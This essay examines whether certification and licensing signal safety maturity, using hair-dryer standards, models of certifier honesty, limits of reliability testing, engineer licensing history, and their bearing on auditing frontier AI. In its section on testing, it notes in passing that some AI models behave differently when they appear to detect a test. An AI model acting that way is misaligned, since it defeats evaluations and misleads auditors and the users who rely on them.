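# Independent Certification and Practitioner Licensing as Markers of Safety Maturity

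## Certification, licensing and auditing: the terms and the conditions to be tested

Independent certification is a formal statement that something meets a written standard, issued by an organization that neither makes nor buys it. Practitioner licensing requires people to get legal permission before working in an occupation. In the United States, Underwriters Laboratories (UL) began testing electrical products in 1894, Wyoming passed a law to license engineers in 1907, and the federal government started certifying aircraft designs in 1927.

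Credentials such as certificates and licenses are a sign that a field has learned to control its dangers only if they tend to appear where that knowledge already exists or help to produce it. Neither is obvious, even though household wiring and air travel, which have such credentials, are far safer than they once were. The same question now applies to artificial intelligence, because some researchers want outside auditors to examine the companies that train the most capable AI systems.

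### The vocabulary

Much of the working vocabulary comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which write standards for world trade. Their *Conformity assessment* (2020) classifies assessors by their relation to the object they assess. A first party provides the object or is the object. A second party has a user's interest in it, as a buyer does. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user's interest. The classification depends on who controls the work, so an outside consultant who carries out a company's internal audit under that company's direction is still doing first-party work. The standard's examples class some regulators as second parties because they act for consumers, although people ordinarily call government inspectors third parties because they neither make nor buy what they inspect.

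ISO/IEC calls a maker's statement that its own product meets the requirements a "declaration", and a third party's statement that it does a "certification". Accreditation is a third party's statement that a certifier or laboratory is competent, impartial and consistent in a particular kind of work. The body that issued a certificate can suspend or withdraw it, and the repeated checks that keep it valid are called "surveillance". According to ISO/IEC, a certificate does not by itself give anyone a legal guarantee.

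Testing is a narrower activity. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, explains that a test or inspection ends in a report, which a certifier may then use as grounds for a certificate (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018).

ISO/IEC defines an audit as a process of gathering information about an object and judging objectively how far it fulfills requirements. Those requirements must exist before the audit begins. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more broadly. It defines an auditor as a qualified party who systematically examines an organization's activities, records, technologies and claims, either to check them against a standard or to confirm that the organization's statements are accurate. An audit in this sense can go ahead where no standard exists. It can then establish that a company told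 the truth about its precautions, but the auditor has no agreed measure of whether the precautions were enough.

A license is required by law, and practicing without one is an offense. Certification is voluntary unless a law or a customer requires it. Registration means entry on an official list, with or without proof of competence. Some people also use "registration" for the certification of management systems and "registrars" for the certifiers, according to an ISO/IEC standard reproduced by ECIA, an electronics trade association.

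### One appliance, from standard to recall

A hair dryer contains a bare, live heating coil, and people use it beside sinks and bathtubs. *Substantial Product Hazard List* (2011), a rule from the federal Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), cites 110 reported electrocutions from dryers in contact with water between 1980 and 1986.

UL writes standards and tests products against them. In 1985 it revised UL 859, its standard for household grooming appliances. From October 1987 a hair dryer had to protect its user if it fell into water while plugged in and switched off, and from January 1991 it also had to do so while switched on. Makers comply by building a circuit interrupter into the plug, which senses current leaking out of the normal circuit and cuts the power in a fraction of a second. At least three types of interrupter meet the requirement. Carnahan and Phelps recommend standards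 of this sort, which specify how a product must perform and leave the design open. In their example, a standard for water pipes can set the pressure a pipe must withstand, whereas one that dictates the gauge of copper rules out stainless steel.

CPSC's count of deaths follows the changes closely.

| Period | Immersion protection required by UL 859 | Reported electrocutions | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
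| 1980–1986 | None | 110 | 15.7 |
| 1987–1990 | With the switch off (from October 1987) | 39 | 9.75 |
| 1991–1997 | With the switch off or on | 12 | 1.71 |
| 1998–2007 | The same, with most older dryers out of use | 3 | 0.3 |

These are reported deaths before and after a change, with no comparison group, and other improvements, such as interrupters in bathroom wall outlets, may explain part of the fall. But the device prevents the kind of accident that was killing people, and deaths kept falling as old dryers wore out, so the standard very likely caused much of the fall.

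A maker who wants a certificate submits the dryer to UL or another laboratory. When CPSC proposed its rule in 2010, UL's directory listed 16 suppliers whose dryers met UL 859, and the directory of a competitor, Intertek, listed another 42. If the dryer passes, the certifier authorizes the maker to put a registered mark on it. The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) says a mark issued under its program means that the laboratory tested and certified the product and that it complies with the relevant standards.

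OSHA also supervises the laboratories and in effect accredits them, though only for equipment used at work, which would include a salon's dryer but not one at home. It set up the program in 1988 and recognized the first laboratory in 1989, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions for NRTLs and NRTL Applicants*. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Definition and requirements for a nationally recognized testing laboratory* requires a laboratory to have trained staff, proper equipment and written test procedures. The laboratory must also inspect production runs at the factory and check in the field that nobody misuses its mark. It must be "completely independent" of the makers and sellers of what it tests, and of the employers who have to use tested equipment. Recognition lasts five years before renewal, and OSHA can revoke it, as it did with Applied Research Laboratories in February 2008,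 according to ISHN's *OSHA revokes ARL's status as a Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratory* (2008).

Someone then has to act on the result. CPSC's 2011 rule declares any hair dryer without immersion protection a "substantial product hazard", though it does not require makers to have their dryers certified. According to CPSC's *Hand Supported Hair Dryers*, the agency can order a repair, replacement or refund for such dryers, and the government must refuse them entry at the border. CPSC estimated that more than 95 percent of the dryers on sale complied by 2011.

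Hair dryers without the protection are still sold. On December 3, 2026, a Chinese seller recalled about 1,000 unprotected dryers it had sold on Amazon that September and October. CPSC's *Yucenan Recalls Sonew Hair Dryers Due to Risk of Serious Injury* lists no injuries. In July 2024, CPSC had ruled that Amazon was legally responsible for recalling more than 400,000 items from outside sellers, including unprotected hair dryers. The two sides were still discussing a settlement in March 2026, according to Product Safety Letter's *Amazon-CPSC Settlement Pushed Back to at Least April* (2026). Enforcement can take years even when the hazard is familiar and it is easy to see that the bulky safety plug is missing.

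### Products, designs, management systems and people

The mark on a dryer concerns a product. Other certificates concern other objects, and the evidence behind one rarely carries over to the next.

A type certificate is a government's approval of an aircraft design. Every aircraft built under it must match the design, but the certificate doesn't show that the factory built each one correctly, so someone has to check production separately. A management-system certificate covers how an organization runs itself. Carnahan and Phelps describe how the certifier compares a company's written policies and procedures with a standard such as ISO 9001, which deals with quality management, and then audits whether the company follows them. A company could pass and still make a badly designed dryer. Certificates for people rest on evidence of individual skill, often an examination like the one the National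 Registry of Food Safety Professionals runs for food plant workers, but an employer may still ignore a skilled person's advice.

Even within a single product, a certificate covers only what its standard covers. Carnahan and Phelps imagine a coffee pot assessed for electrical safety against a standard that covers the cord but not the heating element. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction errors" for wrong conclusions that come from treating a part as if it were enough to judge the whole. They worry that someone will test an AI model in isolation and conclude that the company running it is managing its risks.

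### Maturity and its markers

A field is mature in safety when it can predict, prevent and learn from its main kinds of failure. Nobody can observe this maturity directly, so people look for markers, which are visible signs that tend to accompany it. A marker's strength as evidence depends on the share of mature fields that have it divided by the share of immature fields that have it. If immature fields acquire credentials as readily as mature ones, this ratio is one and the credentials provide no information about maturity.

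There is some reason to worry about that ratio. *Economics of Occupational Licensing*, a chapter in an old volume from the National Bureau of Economic Research, lists 15,800 professional engineers, 14,500 barbers and 45,500 "beauty culturists" among the larger licensed trades in Illinois in 1958. The chapter also argues, from evidence it describes as informal, that those who administered the licensing laws meant to raise practitioners' incomes. If that is right, a license may reflect how well an occupation has organized itself as much as what its members know about preventing harm.

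Honest credentials can also mislead if the standard behind them omits a serious hazard. Until October 1987, a hair dryer could meet UL 859 without any immersion protection, although immersed dryers were electrocuting about sixteen people a year.

People can also know how to make a product safer before certification requires it. UL adopted its first immersion requirement for hair dryers in 1985, but for about two years a dryer could comply without the remedy that the standard's writers already knew about. Similarly, a single dryer with a working interrupter and no mark protects its owner as well as one with a mark. An observer who looked only for certificates would miss both the writers' knowledge and the unmarked dryer's protection.

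Certification may also produce maturity, which complicates its use as a marker. People who write a pass-or-fail requirement must first agree on what counts as failure, and factory inspectors find faults that manufacturers then fix. Brundage and colleagues expect similar effects in AI: a company that anticipates independent review may build safeguards earlier, and auditors who see inside several companies can spread good practice among them. If they are right, an immature field has a good reason to adopt certification early, and a credential there would show only that the field had begun to mature.

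### Seven conditions

Certification and licensing probably cannot work in every field. The seven conditions below are a working list, not an established one, drawn from comparing cases in which outsiders came to certify products or license people. A field may turn out to manage without one of them.

1. A loss record: people record failures and trace them to causes. CPSC could separate deaths from dryers in water from deaths in fires that dryers had started, which call for a different remedy.
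2. A written standard: someone has set down a requirement precise enough that a product or practice can fail it. "Safe near water" is too vague, whereas "protects the user when immersed with the switch on" is something a dryer either does or does not do.
3. A repeatable test: different testers get the same result from the same object. If UL passed a dryer and Intertek failed an identical one, the mark would mean little.
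4. A stable object: the thing on sale is the thing the tester examined. A maker who fits the interrupter to the laboratory's sample and leaves it off the production line has broken the link.
5. Competent assessors: trained people exist in sufficient number. Americans buy about 23 million hair dryers a year, and a single qualified engineer could not keep up with the suppliers.
6. Independence with access: assessors can see what they need to see and do not depend on those they assess. A laboratory that belongs to the dryer's maker lacks the independence, and one that may not open the plug lacks the access.
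7. Consequences: someone with power acts on a refusal, and on a bad assessor. Officials have seized unprotected dryers at ports and destroyed them, and OSHA can strike a laboratory off its list.

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) suggests third-party testing where the risks of non-compliance are high, the market demands it or regulations require it. These are reasons to want an outside test, but a field can have all of them without having a test that works.

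Before CPSC adds a product to its hazard list, it must find that the safety feature is readily observable, that a voluntary standard addresses it, that the standard has reduced injuries, and that most of the products on sale comply. An agency needs a loss record to make the finding about injuries, and it can judge compliance only against a requirement that products can fail. None of the four findings concerns the testers' competence or independence. CPSC made all four for hair dryers in 2011, twenty years after the full immersion requirement took effect.

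## Theory: what a certificate can and cannot tell the person who relies on it

A shopper can see the bulky plug on a hair dryer but not whether the circuit inside the plug works. The maker is in a better position to know. Economists call this difference in knowledge asymmetric information, and they have explained how a certifier could eliminate it and why a certifier might prefer not to do so.

### How hidden quality spoils a market

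Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) uses second-hand cars to show that hidden quality can stop trade altogether. Suppose that cars are worth between $0 and $20,000 to their owners, with equal numbers at every value, and that each car is worth 50% more to a buyer. Every car ought to be sold. But only the owner knows what a car is worth, so all cars must sell at the same price. At $10,000, owners offer only the cars worth less than that to them. Those cars are worth $5,000 on average to their owners and $7,500 to buyers, so nobody will pay $10,000. If the price drops to $7,500, owners withdraw the best of the remaining cars, and buyers will pay only $5,625 for the rest. The same happens at every price, so nobody sells a car.

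Even a very crude certificate from an honest inspector could make much of this trade possible. Suppose it confirmed only that a car was worth at least $10,000 to its owner. Certified cars would be worth an average of $15,000 to their owners and $22,500 to buyers, so all of them could sell at $20,000. Uncertified cars would still not sell.

Akerlof listed several institutions that reduce uncertainty about quality, including guarantees, brand names and the licensing of doctors, lawyers and barbers. He also warned that such institutions can concentrate power, with bad effects of their own.

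Leland (1979), in *Quacks, Lemons and Licensing*, treated a license as a minimum quality standard. A ban on selling cars worth less than $10,000 would revive the trade in better cars just as the inspector's certificate did. Removing the worst suppliers raises average quality, the price rises with it, and better suppliers who had stayed away enter the market. Leland found that a minimum standard makes people better off in some markets but is not generally the best possible remedy. A profession that sets its own standard will probably set it too high, because a higher standard means fewer competitors for its members.

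Licensing also prevents some buyers from knowingly choosing a cheaper, worse service, as they could under certification. According to the blog Healthcare Economist's summary of the model, Leland acknowledged that certification would probably be better even where licensing helps.

Later work narrowed the case for licensing further. Metzger, in a working paper for the Federal Trade Commission, agreed that lemons markets are a general phenomenon but concluded that they do not justify licensing on their own. Leland's stronger results fail if better suppliers have less to gain by working elsewhere. The finance economist Jonathan Berk went further, according to Stanford GSB (2018). He and a co-author built a model in which licensing hurts consumers, and so does informing them about practitioners' quality. In this model, prices are already lower because charlatans are present, and driving them out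 reduces competition.

Berk's argument works best when the buyer bears the harm and has a fair idea of the average risk. Neither is safe to assume with AI. If someone uses an AI system in a cyberattack that takes a hospital offline, the hospital's patients bear the harm, but they didn't buy the system and so got no discount for the risk.

### How paid certifiers behave

The inspector in the car example charged no fee and told the truth, but most real certifiers charge the people whose products they assess. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) examines how much such a certifier would choose to reveal.

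In an extreme case, products are worth anything from $0 to $100 to buyers, again in equal numbers, and a single certifier gives the same certificate to any seller who pays just under $50. Buyers treat a missing certificate as a sign of the worst quality and offer nothing for an uncertified product, so every seller pays. Certified products sell for the average value, $50. The certifier collects nearly all of that, and buyers know no more about quality than before. In the markets Lizzeri studied, a monopoly certifier profits most by revealing only whether quality exceeds some minimal standard, but competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything.

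In practice, certifiers such as UL, which issue pass-or-fail labels, typically keep the exact test results confidential, according to Harbaugh and Rasmusen's *Coarse Grades*. This doesn't prove that they have the motive Lizzeri describes, since a simple mark is also easier for shoppers to use.

Lizzeri took quality as given and assumed that the certifier could observe it. *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) points out that if makers decide how much care to take, as they do with safety, a certificate that everyone receives gives them no reason to take any. The economist Roberto Corrao examined certifiers that have to rely on what the assessed firm reports, as environmental auditors of Indian factories often do, and found that Lizzeri's certifier could not then take all the gains.

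Stahl and Strausz (2017) argue that it is better for sellers to pay for certification than for buyers to. When sellers pay, buyers become suspicious of a seller who has no certificate, so they learn something even from its absence. If buyers pay instead, they learn nothing from a missing certificate, and the certifier profits from keeping the market opaque because buyers' uncertainty brings it business.

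A certifier can also take a bribe. Strausz (2004), in *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, modeled a certifier that meets a new producer in each period and can sell it a false top rating. Buyers discover the true quality once they use the product, and they never again trust a certifier they have caught lying. The certifier stays honest if

δπ / (1 − δ) ≥ b,

where π is its expected honest profit per period, b is the largest bribe on offer and δ is the value today of a dollar received next period. The left side is everything it stands to lose.

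Suppose products are worth between $0 and $100 and inspection costs nothing. An honest certifier then makes the most profit by charging $25. Half the producers pay this fee, so the certifier's average profit per producer, π, is $12.50. A producer with a poor product can sell it uncertified for $25 or with a false top rating for $100, so it will pay a bribe of up to $75. If the certifier receives the whole bribe, it stays honest only if it values a dollar next period at 86 cents or more today. If two certifiers split the work at the same fee, each has half as much future profit to lose, and the minimum rises to 92 cents. Strausz concluded that honest certification requires high fees, sometimes higher than a monopolist would otherwise charge, and that it tends toward monopoly.

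This result is in tension with Lizzeri's, because competition may lead honest certifiers to reveal more but give each of them less reason to stay honest. Strausz applied the result to the US law that separated auditing from consulting after the accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved Enron's false accounts. The separation was meant to protect auditors' honesty, but it also reduced the future income that an auditor would lose by cheating.

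Clients can often avoid the need for a bribe by choosing a sympathetic certifier. In *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*, Lerner and Tirole (2006) show that a tough certifier is less likely to approve a product, but its approval persuades more users. Owners of attractive products have less need to persuade users, so they pick friendlier certifiers and concede less to users. Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2005), in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, found evidence of this pattern in technical standards, where the better ones tended to come from organizations friendlier to their sponsors. A lenient certifier may therefore have excellent clients. But the trade-off exists only if users know which certifiers are lenient. If they don't, choosing a tough certifier raises the client's risk of refusal without making approval more persuasive.

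### Whether the assumptions fit AI auditors

| Assumption | Where it matters | How well it fits AI auditing |
|---|---|---|
| The seller knows the product's quality | Akerlof, Lizzeri, Strausz | Partly. A developer knows its own safeguards but cannot foresee everything a general-purpose model will do. |
| The certifier can observe quality for itself | Lizzeri, Strausz | Only with deep access. In less demanding audits, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them. |
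| Buyers later discover the true quality | Strausz | Well for everyday errors, badly for rare disasters and for security breaches that nobody notices. |
| Users can tell tough certifiers from lenient ones | Lerner and Tirole | Badly. The contracts are rarely public, and developers can influence the scope, timing and publication of an assessment. |
| The product stays as it was when assessed | All of them | Badly. According to Brundage and colleagues, changes can make a finding misleading within days or weeks. |

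Reputation looks like a weak safeguard under these conditions. An auditor that wrongly approves a dangerous model may keep its reputation for years if the danger is slow to appear. It may also depend on a few developers for most of its income, so it can lose future work by refusing one of them. Strausz's certifier never meets the same producer twice, so it does not face this risk.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and observe cooling-off periods when moving between audit work and industry. They also call for standard terms of engagement, to stop companies from shopping for a favorable auditor, and for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. The economic models support the concern about shopping but give less clear guidance on payment, because a badly designed alternative could remove the income that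 makes honesty worthwhile for auditors.

### How much a pass should change a buyer's mind

Pressure on a certifier matters because it changes what a buyer can infer from a pass. Let u be the share of products that are unsafe, s the share of safe products that pass, and f the share of unsafe products that pass. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a certified product is unsafe:

P(unsafe | pass) = uf / (uf + (1 − u)s).

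Suppose 100 of 1,000 products are unsafe, and 99 percent of the safe ones and 20 percent of the unsafe ones pass a certification test. Then 891 safe and 20 unsafe products are certified. A buyer who picks a certified product at random has a 20 in 911 chance of getting an unsafe one, or about 2.2 percent, compared with 10 percent without the test.

Suppose that pressure from clients raises the false-pass rate to 80 percent. Eighty unsafe products then pass, and the chance that a certified product is unsafe becomes 80 in 971, or about 8.2 percent. The certificate is now almost worthless, but outsiders would have trouble noticing because the overall pass rate has risen only from 91 to 97 percent and the tester treats safe products exactly as before. A refusal is still informative, since 20 of the 29 products that fail are unsafe.

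The chance that a certified product is unsafe also depends on how common unsafe products were to begin with. If half of all products were unsafe, a product that passed the honest version of the test would have a 17 percent chance of being unsafe. A new field may have no loss record from which to estimate the starting share, and then nobody can calculate this chance, even if they know the tester's error rates exactly.

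A second certification helps only if it brings new evidence. In the first example, a pass from another certifier with the same error rates would cut the chance from 2.2 percent to about 0.45 percent, provided the two certifiers make unrelated mistakes. If both use the same flawed test, the chance stays at 2.2 percent.

### Why tests cannot rule out very rare failures

Even an honest tester with full access can run only a limited number of trials. If a product fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which for small p is close to e^(−np). That chance drops to 5 percent when np is about 3, so after n trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it when a drug trial finds no cases of a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse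 effects*, a framework for such reviews, advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for the effect, because they may have recorded no cases only because they didn't look.

Some safety-critical equipment on airliners must average less than one failure per billion hours. Showing that by testing alone would take about 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years with one unit. Testing 10,000 units at once would still take 34 years.

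NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) reached the same conclusion by a different method in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They took a stricter target, one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, and calculated that a tester running one system that just met it would wait an average of 1.14 million years for a failure. They added that fault-tolerant systems are so expensive that testers can rarely run more than ten at once.

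Fixing faults as they appear does not solve the problem. Butler and Finelli took data from six programs whose failure rates had fallen as programmers removed bugs, and assumed the trend would continue. Finding the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. They allowed one exception, for a system that rarely receives inputs and that testers can run much faster than real time. If it handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing could be enough.

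AI models have some of the same advantage, because a tester can run many copies at once. But people use them so heavily that even a low bound on the failure rate can allow many failures. A model with no failures in 1,000 trials could have a failure rate as high as 0.3 percent, which at 10 million uses a day means 30,000 failures daily. The true number may be far lower, but bringing the bound down to one failure a day would take 30 million trials without a failure.

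Tens of millions of automated trials may be affordable, but someone or something must judge every result. *Validation of ultra-high dependability… 20 years on* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) describes a similar problem in conventional software, where cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible and the doubt shifted to whether the test setup was realistic and whether the mechanism for judging results could be trusted. If the judge misses one harmful answer in a hundred, a clean record of any length may contain undetected failures.

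The 3/n bound also assumes that testers draw their trials at random from the situations in which people will use the product, and that the product's failure rate stays the same afterward. Hair dryers used in bathrooms come fairly close to meeting these assumptions. AI models do not, because some users search deliberately for inputs that make a model fail, developers keep changing the product, and some models behave differently when they appear to detect a test. Even if a model answers a thousand ordinary questions without failing, that result puts no useful bound on its failure rate under attack.

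### What has to supplement the tests

If testing can't show that a failure is rare enough, the case for a certificate has to draw on analysis of the design, on the process that produced it and on experience in the field. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found that a good development process and a long failure-free test together justify more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more. Small improvements to a proven design also help, although some large programs reach a point where the next fix is as likely to do harm as good.

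A system's design can reduce how reliable its software must be proved to be. Under British nuclear guidelines, as Littlewood and Strigini describe them, engineers could never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed greater reliability had to have a separate safety mechanism as well. Aviation regulators instead accepted documented good practice as a substitute for a measured software failure rate.

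Backups help only if they fail for different reasons. Butler and Finelli give the example of three programs that vote on each output and each fail once in a million runs. If their errors are unrelated, two or more will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But when the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of one program written and ran them on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than unrelated errors would explain. Programmers apparently find the same parts of a problem hard. AI models with similar training data may well share weaknesses too, and using one to check another would then give less protection than you would expect from their separate error rates.

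Engineers still disagree about what to do when a required failure probability cannot be demonstrated. In their 2011 review, Littlewood and Strigini report that some respected practitioners reject failure probabilities for design faults because they think these waste resources and encourage self-delusion, while others defend certification by good practice on the grounds that proof is impossible. Littlewood and Strigini reject both positions. They think an assessor should say so when the evidence supports only limited confidence, and they complain that the industry has collected little evidence on whether its recommended practices work. Their position seems the most useful for someone who relies on a certificate, because that person can at least see how much is unproven.

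Field experience can eventually supply evidence that tests can't, and for a popular AI model it accumulates quickly. A model used 10 million times a day reaches 3 billion uses in 300 days. That is enough to support a claim of less than one failure per billion uses, if the model has not changed and someone has detected and recorded every failure. Until then, its users bear the risk that the certificate could not rule out.

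## Historical record: licensing engineers from 1907

When Wyoming passed the first American law to license engineers in 1907, its officials were worried about bad maps. Licensing is also relevant to safety because it is a way of checking the people who design structures such as dams. A dam can't be tested to failure and then put into service, so its safety depends heavily on its designers' judgment.

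### Bad maps in Wyoming

Since 1890, anyone seeking a right to use Wyoming's water has needed a permit from the state. State engineers judged each application by whether the project was likely to succeed and whether it served the public interest, according to *Order out of Chaos*, a history of the state's water law. Applicants had to supply a map of the streams, canals and reservoirs involved.

Clarence Johnston became state engineer in 1903 and found that lawyers, notaries and other untrained people were drawing many of the maps. According to McGuirt's *The Professional Engineering Century* (2007), their mistakes made the state's records inaccurate and frustrated the staff who supervised water distribution. Johnston and several colleagues wrote a licensing bill, which the legislature passed in 1907. McGuirt describes its opponents only as people who had benefited from the lack of standards.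 They presumably included some of the untrained mapmakers.

Under the new law, anyone who publicly claimed to be an engineer or land surveyor had to register with a state board of examiners. Early laws used the term "registration", but this was a license in the modern sense because Wyoming's applicants had to prove their competence. Wyoming State Archives' *License Applications, 1907-1917* records each candidate's training, experience and percentage test scores, in applications numbered up to 409, or about 40 a year. The certificates in Wyoming State Archives' *Engineer and Surveyor Licenses, 1907-1925* also show a grade of license. The first license went to Charles Bellamy, a 52-year-old engineer and mineral surveyor, on August 8, 1907.

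Accounts differ on what kind of application caused the trouble. Luna (2020), in *Catalysts for Regulation and Licensure in Engineering in the United States*, blames an influx of mining permit applications from people with no engineering background, but the applications were almost certainly for water. Hur, Kleiner and Wang (2018), in *The Influence of Licensing Engineers on Their Labor Market*, quote the law's purpose, which was that "all the surveying and engineering pertaining to irrigation works should be properly done". The confusion may have begun with a letter, quoted by both Luna and McGuirt, in which Johnston mentions "applications for permits" without naming the kind.

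In that letter, Johnston told a friend that "a most astonishing change" had come over the maps and plans within a few months. This is the only direct evidence of the law's effect, and it comes from the man who wrote the bill. He gave no count of defective maps before and after. But his office received and used the maps, so he was well placed to notice a difference. A few months is too short to train anyone, so the quick improvement suggests that the law worked by keeping unqualified people out.

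The law was therefore a response to incompetent paperwork, not to a disaster. Paperwork is an easier problem for a licensing board than safety, because a clerk may notice a bad map within weeks, while a badly designed dam can stand for years before anyone discovers the flaw.

In February 1907, Esteban Biernbaum proposed a similar remedy in the legislature of New Mexico Territory, a bill to create a board of examiners for surveyors. The bill passed the House but then failed, and New Mexico's surveyors did not need a license until 1917, according to LIDAR Magazine's *An Attempt to Regulate Surveying* (2009).

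### Forty years to cover the country

Louisiana passed the second engineering law in 1908, and Florida and Illinois followed in 1915. The figures below combine counts from McGuirt, Luna, LIDAR Magazine's *J. H. Dorroh and the Registration Act* (2009), and the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), which represents licensed engineers. Some of the laws covered only certain kinds of engineer.

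| Year | States with an engineering license law (of 48) |
|---|---|
| 1907 | 1 |
| 1908 | 2 |
| 1915 | 4 |
| 1920 | 10 |
| 1930 | 27 |
| 1934 | 28 |
| 1937 | 40 |
| 1940 | 45 |
| 1947 | 48 |

Counts of the states with engineer licensing laws in the early 1930s are rough. Calef's *The Relation of the State Registration Law to County Engineers* gives 24 around that time, while NSPE's *Professional Regulation* gives 29 for 1932. Montana was the last state to pass one, in 1947.

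Engineers often say that disasters led to licensing laws, and in two states they did. The St. Francis Dam, north of Los Angeles, failed on March 12, 1928, and killed at least 400 people. California created its licensing board the following year. In 1937, a natural gas leak blew up a school in New London, Texas, killing about 300 people, and Texas created a board within months. Luna names no other state where a disaster led to the law, and thinks these two passed their laws much faster than others, some of which spent more than four years discussing theirs.

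The dates don't support a larger role for disasters. By the time the school exploded, 40 states already had licensing laws. There is no sign that other states rushed to follow California, since the number with laws barely changed between 1930 and 1934. Growth was fastest between 1934 and early 1937, when about 12 states passed them and neither disaster was recent.

Both states also addressed the danger more directly. Texas required gas companies to add strong-smelling chemicals called thiols to natural gas so that people would notice leaks. California set up a dam safety program that covered dams built by cities. Either measure could work even if engineers were no better than before, so it is hard to credit licensing with any later improvement.

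Organized engineers probably did more than disasters to spread the laws. The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) supported Wyoming's law but otherwise resisted state licensing at first. It published a model law in 1910, and many civil engineering associations came to favor licensing as a way to control which parts of their work the states would regulate, according to Hur and colleagues. NSPE, founded in 1934, partly credits its members for the laws that 17 states passed between 1935 and 1940.

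These engineers wanted to protect the public, but they also wanted better standing and pay. David Steinman, the bridge builder who founded NSPE, said the laws were necessary for public safety and for "the good name of the profession". Calef, who had carried Indiana's law through the legislature in 1921 and later sat on its board, blamed inexperienced men for millions of dollars in losses on public works. He also told fellow engineers that they could charge what they were worth only once the public had become "engineer-minded". The spread of licensing is therefore weak evidence that engineers had learned to prevent failures, because a well-organized profession had reasons to seek licenses either way.

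### Early boards and their examinations

Ten states had licensing boards by 1920, and none accepted another's licenses. Seven sent representatives to a meeting in Chicago that November, where they founded what is now the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES). By 1925, members were issuing cards that let an engineer licensed in one state work in another. In 1932, the council adopted a Model Law with uniform guidelines for licensing.

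The examinations remained inconsistent for much longer. McGuirt recounts that some boards gave only oral examinations and others only written ones. People trained in logic could pass many of the examinations without knowing much engineering, and other examinations mainly tested whether a candidate had memorized complicated equations.

In 1931, a committee of the council recommended that the examination include at least two days of written papers, with about three quarters of the material the same for every candidate. It opposed exempting engineering graduates from the papers, and it wanted successful candidates licensed as engineers without a named specialty. According to Calef, the aim was to test a broad grasp of mathematics and physics. An engineer who passed could still have little experience with the kind of structure a client wanted.

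Many early license holders may have faced little scrutiny. Oregon's board, OSBEELS, granted 1,189 certificates to engineers in its first two years, starting in 1919. When the state began to license surveyors in 1943, a grandfather clause let people already in the trade apply, and the board approved 181 of 195 applications. Such clauses make a new law easier to pass, but a license granted under one can show little more than that its holder was working when the law took effect.

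A common examination on engineering fundamentals was introduced in 1965, when 30 states gave candidates the same 30 questions on ten subjects. A national examination in professional practice followed a year later. Every licensing board was using both examinations by 1984.

### How a license works today

Candidates now usually must earn a four-year degree from an accredited program, pass the Fundamentals of Engineering examination, complete four years of progressively more responsible work under a licensed engineer, and pass the Principles and Practice of Engineering examination. Many states also require continuing education. The degree became a strict requirement only slowly. Wyoming let people without an approved degree qualify until June 30, 1991, according to the Wyoming Legislature's *2010 Wyoming Statutes* (2010).

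Only a licensed professional engineer may sign and seal plans and submit them to a public authority for approval, according to NSPE. The seal identifies the engineer in "responsible charge", who directly controlled and personally supervised the engineering work. Unlicensed engineers may do much of the calculation and drawing, but a licensed engineer must answer for the result. The Wyoming Legislature's *Article 6* also requires a licensed engineer to supervise the construction of public works in the state. Anyone there who wants to use surface water still needs a map by a licensed engineer or surveyor, according to the University of Wyoming Extension.

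Boards investigate complaints and can suspend or revoke a license. The best-known American case began on July 17, 1981, when two suspended walkways in the lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, Missouri, fell onto a crowd at a dance. The collapse killed 114 people and injured more than 200.

One walkway hung at the fourth floor, directly above another at the second. In the original drawings, long steel rods ran from the roof through the beams of the upper walkway and down to the lower one. The nut under each beam had to support only the walkway resting on it. The company making the steelwork proposed replacing each long rod with two shorter ones, one to hang the upper walkway from the roof and the other to hang the lower walkway from the upper one's beams. This doubled the load on the nuts under the upper beams, because those nuts now had to support both walkways.

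The engineering firm approved the change without calculating whether the new connection would hold. Investigators from the National Bureau of Standards later found that even the original connection could bear only about 60 percent of the load the city's building code required.

Prosecutors found no grounds for criminal charges, but Missouri's licensing board brought a case against Jack Gillum, whose seal was on the structural drawings, and Daniel Duncan, who had managed the project for him. The engineers argued that industry custom made the steel company responsible for designing such connections. The state's Administrative Hearing Commission rejected this argument in 1985 and found both men guilty of gross negligence. The board revoked their Missouri licenses in 1986, and an appeals court upheld its decision in 1988.

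Several firms had handled the connection and each could blame another after the accident, but the seal had already established legal responsibility, as intended. The seal had not made anyone check the connection beforehand. Both engineers held valid licenses when the walkways fell, and the board took more than four years to revoke their licenses. Bracken, writing for Florida's licensing board, warns that a license does not guarantee that an engineer is performing competently, and that the lack of one does not show incompetence.

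### The industrial exemption

Most American engineers have no license. NSPE counts more than 500,000 license holders, about 28 percent of the country's 1.8 million engineers. In 2012, 31 percent of civil engineers had a license, compared with about 9 percent of electrical and industrial engineers, according to Hur and colleagues.

The main reason is the industrial exemption, under which engineers who work for a manufacturer on its own products usually don't need a license. Large companies such as General Electric had exemptions early on, according to ASEE Prism's *Becoming an Engineer* (2019). Employers had mostly opposed strict licensing, but Hur and colleagues found that they would accept it if they could keep using unlicensed people for most tasks. NSPE's *Professional Licensing Exemptions* counts 53 states and territories that now have some kind of exemption.

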